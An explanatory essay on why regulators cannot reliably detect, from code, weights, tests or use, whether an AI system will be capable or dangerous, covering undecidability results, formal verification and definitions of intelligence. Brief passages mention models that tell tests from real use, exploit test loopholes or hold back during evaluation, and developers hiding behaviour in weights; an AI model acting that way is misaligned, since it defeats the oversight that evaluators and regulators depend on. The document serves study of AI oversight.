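# Detecting whether a program will yield a highly capable or dangerous agent, and why the difficulty makes AI regulation hard

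## What has to be detected, and at which stages one could look

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide which systems their rules should cover. That decision depends mostly on how capable a system will be and whether it will do harm. Regulators would like to know both before the system exists, or at least before anyone relies on it. They could examine the code that produces the system, the plan for running that code, or the finished system, but no known test reliably detects these properties at any of those stages.

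Much of the concern is about agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that because agents act on their own, people have less chance to step in before a mistake causes harm.

### How a training program becomes an agent

Programmers write the behavior of conventional software directly. For modern AI, they write a training program that produces a model, which is a very large mathematical function. The function's behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights (or parameters), which start out random. The training program feeds the model data, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

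In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of Python. The program trains a model on 32,000 names. At each step, it takes one name and has the model predict each letter from the letters before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. The program uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each of the model's 4,192 weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the value for guessing blindly among 27 symbols (−log(1/27)), to about 2.37. The model can then produce invented names such as "karia" and "alerin", although nobody wrote a rule about where vowels go. Whatever the model has learned about names is in its weights, so someone reading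 the 200 lines of code would not find it.

Large language models are trained with the same loop, on trillions of fragments of internet text instead of the names. This pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a model that continues documents. Post-training makes the model more useful. Developers train it further on curated examples, such as conversations worth imitating, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

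Finally, developers build a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. To make an agent, developers add memory, a browser, control of a computer, and code that lets the model plan and act repeatedly towards a goal. These additions are called scaffolding. They don't change the model's weights, so the same weights can answer homework questions behind a filter in one product and operate a computer unattended in another. An examiner who has studied only the model therefore still has to study the agent.

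### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do when someone prompts, trains or equips it to perform as well as possible, while a propensity is something it tends to do when left to act. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction. For example, being able to write working malware on request is a capability, whereas slipping malware into a customer's code without being asked is a propensity. A method that is good at detecting one can be useless for detecting the other.

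Danger usually involves both capability and propensity, and their relative importance depends on who holds the weights. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a propensity that further training can remove. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so their risk of misuse depends almost entirely on capability. Propensity matters much more for an agent that works unsupervised inside a company.

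Researchers have mostly worked on measuring capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this imbalance to the lack of a proper formal model of propensity. Capability has had one for decades in item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, a test-taker with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), so more ability always helps. More of a propensity does not always help, since an agent that manages money, for example, can be too averse to risk as well as not averse enough. The paper therefore extends the model by giving each task a lower and an upper bound, with success likely when the propensity lies between them. The first version covered only four propensities (risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to give opinions on subjects one doesn't know), and none of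 them is the kind that would worry a regulator most. The *Battery*, from October 2026, adds more, but this is still a very young research instrument.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Capability is hard to detect because evaluators see only performance. They try to close the gap through elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out a model's best performance. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may mean only that the evaluators did not try hard enough or that the model held back.

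### The same code, a toy or a frontier model

Karpathy's projects are a convenient test of how much an inspector could learn from the training program alone, because they are public and short. Turning *microgpt* into a product like ChatGPT takes a long list of changes to the data, the hardware and the size of the network, but in Karpathy's words "none of them alter the core algorithm". A larger project, *nanochat*, has essentially one setting, the number of layers in the network, and the program works out everything else from it. At about 24 to 26 layers, it produces a model on a par with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, for about $48. OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000. More layers give a more capable model from the same files. Karpathy's notes, reposted as *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), describe language models as a family with a single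 dial, the amount of computation the developer wants to spend.

That amount, the training compute, is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the usual approximation for large language models of the standard dense design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are the word fragments a program cuts text into. The 6 is about how many operations each parameter takes part in for each token. These are one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more operations when the program works out the corrections.

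*Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run small enough to check by hand. Karpathy's program of about 4,000 lines trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.24 × 10^8) × (10^10), or about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For eight A100 chips running for 90 minutes, the Commission's own assumptions of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation give about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 13%, within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

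GPT-3 was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI announced it in 2020. Karpathy tentatively remarked that its design hardly differed from GPT-2's, except that it could take in twice as much text at once. OpenAI trained the largest version, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, some 42,000 times the compute of the $20 run. An inspector comparing the two training programs would see different numbers in the settings and a good deal of engineering to spread the work over many chips, but nothing in the learning procedure that showed which one would produce a frontier model.

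The example slightly understates what an inspector would know, since a real one would also ask for the settings. It also covers only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A training plan that left out the reinforcement learning would miss much of what makes a current model capable.

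### Four stages at which a regulator could look

Someone could examine an AI system at four stages: the code and training plan, the finished weights, tests of behaviour, and use in the world. The evidence improves with each stage but arrives later. A framework in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), which divides an AI system's life similarly, adds the sensible rule that a decision at each stage should be judged only by the information available at that stage. Otherwise a method can look good because it uses later knowledge, as when someone finds warning signs in a training plan after learning how the model turned out.

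A regulator can first examine the code and training plan, when it can still refuse permission before anything dangerous exists. The plan discloses the design, the data, the intended compute and the reinforcement learning tasks. Several laws use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover because compute is the easiest of these to quantify. Researchers can also forecast a model's average prediction error from the plan. Neither figure specifies what the model will be able to do, let alone what it will tend to do.

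Finished weights exist only once the developer has paid for the training run, and by then staff can use the model inside the company and a thief can copy it. The weights ought to be the ideal place to look, because in principle they contain everything that determines the model's behaviour, but they are hard to understand. Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate subcommittee that July, that nobody could doubt that the new systems worked, yet "their internal principles of operation remain a mystery". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted that December, adds that anyone with access can examine the internals, but understanding them is largely impossible. Russell contrasted this with most of the history of AI, when engineers assembled systems from parts they had designed and could usually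 predict whether a change would improve performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

Tests of behaviour need a running model, so they come during training at the earliest, and often in the weeks before release. Testers give the model tasks and record what it does, so they don't have to interpret its weights, but they see only a sample of its behaviour. The *Report* uses "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a company later connects the model to new tools, the resulting system is in effect untested.

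Use in the world provides the most realistic evidence, but it comes last, when a harmful system may already have done harm. Use is also harder to monitor than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that oversight of training deals with a few large customers who book chips for long jobs, while oversight of use deals with an enormous stream of small, often automated requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. People who run open-weight models on their own machines are outside the monitoring altogether, and if such a model proves dangerous, its developer cannot recall it.

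### What a regulator would want from a test

An ideal test would work from the training plan, before training begins. It would be affordable, which rules out the most obvious method, doing the training run and examining the result. That method would also create any dangerous system the test was meant to prevent. The test would be hard to game, since developers have money at stake and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. It would rarely pass a dangerous system as safe (a false negative) or flag a safe one as dangerous (a false positive).

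False positives and false negatives trade off against each other, and the rarity of dangerous systems makes the trade-off worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 training runs would yield a dangerous model, and that a test is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It will catch nine or ten of the dangerous runs but also flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in fifty will be genuine. A regulator who responds by demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm will let more dangerous models through. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, since a false positive delays a useful product while the damage from a false negative may be impossible to undo.

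Nuclear regulators have an easier task, at least in this respect. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, while most power reactors need 3 to 5% and weapons typically need around 90%. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and a mass spectrometer can measure the proportions of isotopes in a speck of dust. Inspectors may fail to find a hidden plant, but once they have a sample, they can measure how close the material is to weapons grade, which bears directly on the danger.

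Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), judged AGI much harder to detect than nuclear technology. By AGI they meant AI at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They argued that nuclear weapons require substantial infrastructure and AGI needs much less, though they acknowledged that cutting-edge research might need investments large enough to notice. Their argument is now weak for frontier models, whose training occupies vast numbers of chips. It is stronger for imitators, because developers can now train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also argued, and this still holds, that there is no clear way to define dangerous AGI, so even inspectors with unlimited surveillance would be unsure what to look for. An inspector in a data centre can count the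 chips and meter the electricity, but both readings could be identical for training runs that produce a harmless model and a dangerous one of the same size.

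## Proofs about whether a program's behaviour can be decided from its text

At the earliest stage, a regulator would like to work out what a program will do from its text. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. Several researchers have applied that result to AI and concluded that nobody could build a fully reliable detector of harmful systems. The mathematics is correct, but it limits regulators less than that conclusion suggests.

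### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p would halt if given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "loops", D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D loops. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

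Even a short program that doesn't refer to itself can be as hard to predict as an open problem in mathematics is to solve. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A dozen lines of code can check these even numbers in order and stop at the first counterexample. Determining whether this program halts would settle the conjecture.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result about halting to a broad class of questions about what programs do. He proved, in what is now called Rice's theorem, that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output the program gives for each input, as "never outputs a working password" does. Length is a syntactic property, because two programs that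 give the same output for every input can still differ in length.

Syntactic properties, such as the number of lines of code, can be easy to decide. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also stresses that Rice's theorem only rules out methods that would decide a behavioural property for every program. People can still work out what a particular program does, and programmers do so daily.

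### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2021, applied these results to superintelligence, by which they meant an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They granted the most favourable case, in which someone has already written down precisely what counts as harm. A perfect harm-checker would then be a program that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and determines correctly whether running R on D would harm humans. They showed that it would also solve the halting problem:

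1. Choose any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that run ever finishes, carries out some explicit harmful action.
3. Running T on I is an isolated calculation that hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and the answer "harmless" means that T runs forever.
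5. This would work for every T and every I, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues defined containment as a control program that lets R run if and only if R is harmless. Such a program would need the harm-checker, so it cannot exist either. They connected the result with superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world.

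The first assumption also holds for an ordinary laptop, which can simulate any other program until it runs out of memory, so the proof applies to spreadsheets as well as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They observe that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that no app has done so. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that this question can't be answered with computability theory.

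They argued that, by Rice's theorem, whether a program displays superintelligence is also undecidable, so "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They stated the theorem for any non-trivial property of a program, leaving out the condition that the property must be semantic. The omission matters little for harm, at least if harm depends only on a program's outputs, but it matters more for intelligence.

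### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

The proof rules out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never errs. A regulator can give up one of these requirements, most naturally a definite verdict every time. A checker that outputs "harmful", "harmless" or "unknown" can be right whenever it gives a verdict, and the theorem implies only that it must output "unknown" for some programs. Alternatively, the regulator can require the developer to supply a proof that the program is harmless, and forbid running any program without one. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is a routine calculation.

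Neither scheme meets the definition of containment that Alfonseca and colleagues used, because both block some harmless programs. A regulator can eliminate false negatives by accepting enough false positives, most simply by banning every program. How much this restricts people depends on how often the checker outputs "unknown" for programs they want to run, which the theorem doesn't establish. The share could be tiny for programs written with verification in mind and close to 100% for large neural networks.

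Computer viruses provide a precedent. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. He imagined a program that runs a supposedly perfect detector on itself and spreads only if the detector passes it. The detector is wrong either way: if it flags the program, the program never spreads and so isn't a virus, and if it passes the program, the program spreads. Virus writers do something similar in practice when they test their work on commercial scanners before releasing it. Antivirus software still became a large industry, because a scanner that recognises most of the viruses in circulation is useful.

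The comparison is only partly reassuring. Makers of virus scanners have enormous collections of known viruses to learn from, and imperfect detection works for them because they can be wrong fairly often and issue an update after a new virus gets through. Regulators of AI have few examples of dangerous models, and a single miss might cause irreversible harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver to illustrate how hard inspection is. Among Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape) with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that starts on a blank tape and leaves the most symbols on it before halting. In 2016 the five-state record holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. Researchers believed that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever, but could not prove it. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if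 five states were this hard, inspecting a superintelligent machine must be harder. In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, and the record stood. This was possible even though no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it halts.

### Intelligence, speed and time limits

Fox objects to the claim that intelligence is undecidable, arguing that intelligence is not a purely semantic property. Fox suggests that people would have been less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even if the answers were identical. A property that depends on speed can differ between two programs with the same outputs, so it is syntactic in the technical sense and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Fox makes a similar argument about containment, since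 a program could write a secret into its memory, where an observer might read it, and then erase it without ever outputting it.

Fox is right that the published proof does not cover such properties, but a small change to the reduction shows that they are undecidable too. Suppose that some program G solves tasks of every size brilliantly and fast. We can then write a new program that takes a task described in n symbols and first runs program T on input I for n steps. If T has halted by then, the new program outputs nonsense. Otherwise, it passes the task to G. The extra steps take little time, so the new program solves tasks of every size brilliantly and fast if and only if T never halts on I. Therefore, no algorithm can recognise intelligence in every program, as long as the definition of intelligence covers tasks of unlimited size and allows a slight delay.

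However, if there is a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, an examiner can always get an answer by running the program on every task and stopping it when time runs out. Benchmarks work this way, and theorems about halting don't rule them out. They can still miss abilities that the list doesn't cover or that the examiner failed to bring out.

The same construction shows why guaranteeing that a program halts would not establish that it is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no one can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard of acceptable behaviour. They propose that developers build alignment into the architecture instead of checking for it afterwards, and use only architectures guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps. An examiner can then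 run the model on any chosen input and be sure of seeing the result. But a program could run T on I for n steps, where n is the length of its input, and do harm if T has halted by then. This program always stops, and it is harmless on every input exactly when T runs forever. If inputs can be arbitrarily long, an examiner who tries one after another may never reach the harmful ones.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues without using Turing's result that no one can predict every decision of a smarter system. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which is a contradiction. But someone with a copy of the system could predict its decisions by running it. The argument also concerns exact actions, which a regulator rarely needs to know. Yampolskiy points out that Deep Blue's developers could not predict its chess moves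 but could predict that it would try to win. Deep Blue's strength was in that sense easier to predict than its individual moves, and Yampolskiy adds that statistical prediction remains possible.

### Finite machines

Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have limited memory. A computer with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states. If it runs for more than 2^b steps without new input, it must have been in some state twice, and it will repeat itself forever. Exhaustive search can therefore decide whether a program on a real machine halts and, in principle, whether it causes harm, if somebody has defined harm. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466, which is too many to search in practice.

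The halting problem does not arise for a language model's individual predictions, because the model performs a fixed number of calculations to predict each token. Its input also has a maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though far too large to test them all. GPT-2 accepted up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^4814 different inputs of full length. Agents are harder to analyse, because the scaffolding runs the model in a loop with no fixed end and gives it files and web pages that serve as extra memory.

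Instead of trying every input, an examiner could reason about the network's structure. In a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each unit passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once the examiner fixes which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, whose properties are easy to check. But k units have 2^k on-off patterns. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in a specified range violates a given property is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed solution (here, an input that violates the property), but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case.

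This result concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues did better than that. They verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units and hence 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns. Their program could discard most patterns without examining them individually. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million comparable units and uses all of them again for every token. The properties that Katz and colleagues verified were also numerical, such as limits on the score the network gives to one manoeuvre when the other aircraft is far away. Nobody has an equivalent statement for "will not help to make a weapon".

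### What formal verification achieved in 2026

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification. It now works on more than the highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, that Alfonseca and colleagues thought it suited. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone.

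The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether any crash it. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that an automatic procedure converted each test into a formal statement that no input up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. Claude then had to prove the statement in a form that the Rocq proof checker accepts. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

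The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, which is too many to check one by one, so the proofs relied on the program's structure instead. People had written the libraries to be understood, with loops and checks that serve identifiable purposes, and a proof can use those purposes step by step. The libraries are vastly bigger than a five-state Turing machine, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a program is to verify. Rice's theorem did not prevent these proofs, because they did not require a method that works on every program. Where a library had a bug, Claude could change the library until the statement became true.

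Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that proofs never give complete certainty, because trusting a proof means trusting its verifier, which needs a verifier of its own, and so on without end. In practice this regress does little harm if the last verifier is small. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a proof checker is a small piece of code that has itself been verified, and that if an AI writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI must try again. A regulator could therefore accept a proof from an AI it does not trust, though it would still have to trust the mathematical model of the computer. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports progress there too, with a machine-checked proof about the behaviour of an entire Linux program's machine code, so nobody needs to assume that the compiler is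 free of bugs.

A proof covers only what its specification describes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October proofs apply to 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but they don't generally establish that its output is right. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of testing a program proved correct in Lean, another proof checker. In 105 million test runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. Testing found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover.

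Writing for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and modelling the system. Even for ordinary software, much of what people expect of a program has never been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that violate these unwritten expectations. These bugs are harder than usual to find because they rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for.

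"Dangerous" is an extreme example of a property that nobody has precisely specified. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben's questions about harm, such as whether insulting people or lying to them counts, and how likely an injury must be before an action that risks it is harmful. Anyone writing a specification would have to answer these questions and then translate the answers into conditions on a program's outputs. But the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who reads it, such as a list of a building's security weaknesses read by its owner or by a burglar. The specification would therefore have to describe much of the world as well as the program.

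The available proofs would not separate safe models from dangerous ones. Someone could prove that *microgpt*, Karpathy's 200-line training program, never crashes and computes every correction to the weights exactly. The proof would be just as valid if the same procedure, with more data and computation, produced a dangerous model. Verification is more useful for the software around a model. Whether a sandbox ever lets a program open a network connection is a precise question about human-written code, and a proof could rule out whole classes of escape. But that proof would not show what the model tends to do with the access it is allowed.

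### Newer proofs about AI verifiers and alignment

If human inspectors cannot keep up, an AI might do the inspecting. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) studies an AI system that checks whether programs always terminate and may answer "don't know". The paper calls the system accurate if it is never wrong when it answers, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case for which a human has a proof. It proves that no system can be all three.

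In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. A programmer writes a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if the answer is "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the program is well-behaved, even though A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to finding routes through networks, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

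The theorem covers checkers that can answer "don't know", so the objection that worked against Alfonseca and colleagues does not work here. It still does not rule out a very useful checker. Under the paper's definition, a checker is less than human-level if it fails on one program built around it, even if it handles every other program anyone has written. That failure is also safe, since A withholds approval from a program that deserved it. The human's proof assumes that A is accurate because A is "trusted", and Panigrahy and Sharan note that such trust may rest on incomplete testing and be mistaken.

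*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further, arguing that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time. For a fixed system, the paper starts from Rice's theorem, then considers the finite case. Checking one finite system is decidable but can be intractable, while checking a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. The paper raises this as an objection to Melo and colleagues, whose halting machines are easier to check one at a time but not all together. It concludes that no verifier can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and fast at once.

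The argument so far is plausible, but one step is too strong. The paper infers from a standard conjecture, P ≠ PSPACE, that some specifications take at least exponential time to verify, but the conjecture rules out only polynomial-time procedures. For a regulator, completeness is the obvious requirement to give up, and a licence needs to cover only the system that the developer will deploy. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system able to rewrite itself might turn into any other system, so the second half of the argument treats self-modification as a rule that replaces each program with a new one. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will leave its safety status unchanged. The paper infers from this that a system can be certified safe in advance only if its behaviour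 has stopped changing.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the inference. It applies, for example, to a rule that replaces every program with one that never outputs anything, if such a program counts as unsafe, as the paper's theorem assumes. Anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that the next one will be unsafe, so the undecidable cases all come from not knowing whether the current program is safe. The theorem does not cover a system in which a fixed external checker allows only changes that come with a valid proof of safety, because no safe program ever becomes unsafe. That system can keep changing and stay certified at every step. The scheme would reject many good changes and would need the specification that nobody has, but generality alone does not rule it out.

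Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot supervise the first, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. Proof checking is an exception. Claude wrote the 180 million lines of proofs for the 123 libraries, and a program that needed no intelligence checked them. The argument is stronger where no formal specification exists and the supervisor must use judgement, as is usual with AI systems today.

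All these arguments are about an examiner who receives a program from someone else. Fox quotes Stuart Russell's reply that developers are in a different position because they decide what goes into their machines. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem would matter much less to a developer who built a system together with a proof about its behaviour. But companies train frontier models and then try to find out what they have made, so they are closer to the examiner's position than Russell's reply suggests, and regulators are already in the examiner's position.

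### A hope that structure can be certified

An exact proof about a large network may be unattainable, but researchers might settle for something weaker. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has looked for a way to certify that a network behaves well for a reason and not by luck. Eric Neyman, a researcher there, stated the hope behind this work precisely in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

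Neyman's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3n bits into another without losing information. It is about circuits in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. In a random circuit, each has about one chance in a million of producing an output with the same ending, so about a million of them should do so. A circuit in which none did would be extremely unlikely unless something in its structure prevented it.

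The conjecture is that such a reason always exists and is short enough to check. More exactly, there is a fast checker that takes a circuit and a piece of advice of limited length. Some advice makes the checker accept any given circuit that has the property, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The figure is 99% because a checker that never accepted a circuit lacking the property would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Neyman therefore lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice can fall short of a proof.

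A trained network would take the circuit's place, and the coincidence would be that it never does some specified thing on any of its astronomically many inputs. The advice would explain how the weights bring this about. If the conjecture or something like it is true, good behaviour across all inputs might be explained and confirmed without testing every input. The conjecture would not define harm or provide a way to find the advice. The exceptions it allows also matter, because a developer who wanted to deceive a regulator would not choose a circuit at random.

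Cryptographic results give a reason to worry about that developer. Under widely accepted assumptions, a developer can hide behaviour in some networks so well that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal it. This is compatible with the conjecture, which requires only that a short explanation exists for a network that does behave well. An outside inspector might never find that explanation, so the developer would have to supply it, perhaps by building it up alongside the network during training.

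## Formal definitions of intelligence and agency, and whether they yield a test

Researchers have written several precise definitions of "intelligent" and "agent", but none of "dangerous". If a regulator could measure intelligence or agency in a program, it would at least have a test for capability, or for the kind of system that most needs watching. The most general definition cannot be computed, and researchers have so far tried the others mainly in toy worlds.

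### Universal intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions of intelligence from many psychologists. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the score of the agent π. An agent here is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes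 it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

One environment might be a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Always guessing one head is the best strategy for fair coins. An agent that keeps count, and changes its guess if the coins seem biased, will score higher under the formula, because the formula covers the whole set E, which includes games with biased coins. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a crude program that records which actions have worked, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

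That is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence but a problem for a regulator, because a system that excelled only at designing pathogens would score low for the same reason as Deep Blue. The measure also does not capture propensity, since it assumes the agent's goal is whatever the environment rewards.

The score cannot be computed because it depends on K, which cannot be computed. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string of bits. A programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above one million bits. The second program would need only the code for calculating K, a few more lines and the number one million, which might take some thousands of bits. It would therefore describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity of more than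 a million.

We can approximate K from above by running more and more programs for longer and keeping the shortest one that produces the required output. But we can't be sure when to stop, because a shorter program may still be running, and the halting problem means there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". Any such test would have to run the agent on a finite sample of environments. An examiner could do this without seeing the weights, but the test would be a benchmark with an unusually principled choice of tasks, and it could miss abilities as other benchmarks do.

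The weights given to the environments are also open to dispute, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so two laboratories using different languages could rank the same agents differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses measuring intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) that Legg and Hutter use to justify the weights.

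### AIXI and the length of a program

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent π with the highest possible score Υ(π). It considers every environment in E that fits what it has observed, giving simpler ones more weight. It works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

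A very short description can therefore specify an extremely capable agent. An inspector will never encounter AIXI, because running it would require computing K, but nearly the same point holds for a short program that somebody could write. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes such a program, which predicts the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and copies the next symbol from the first of them in a fixed order. It eventually predicts without error any sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the first n symbols. This covers practically every sequence that anyone could compute.

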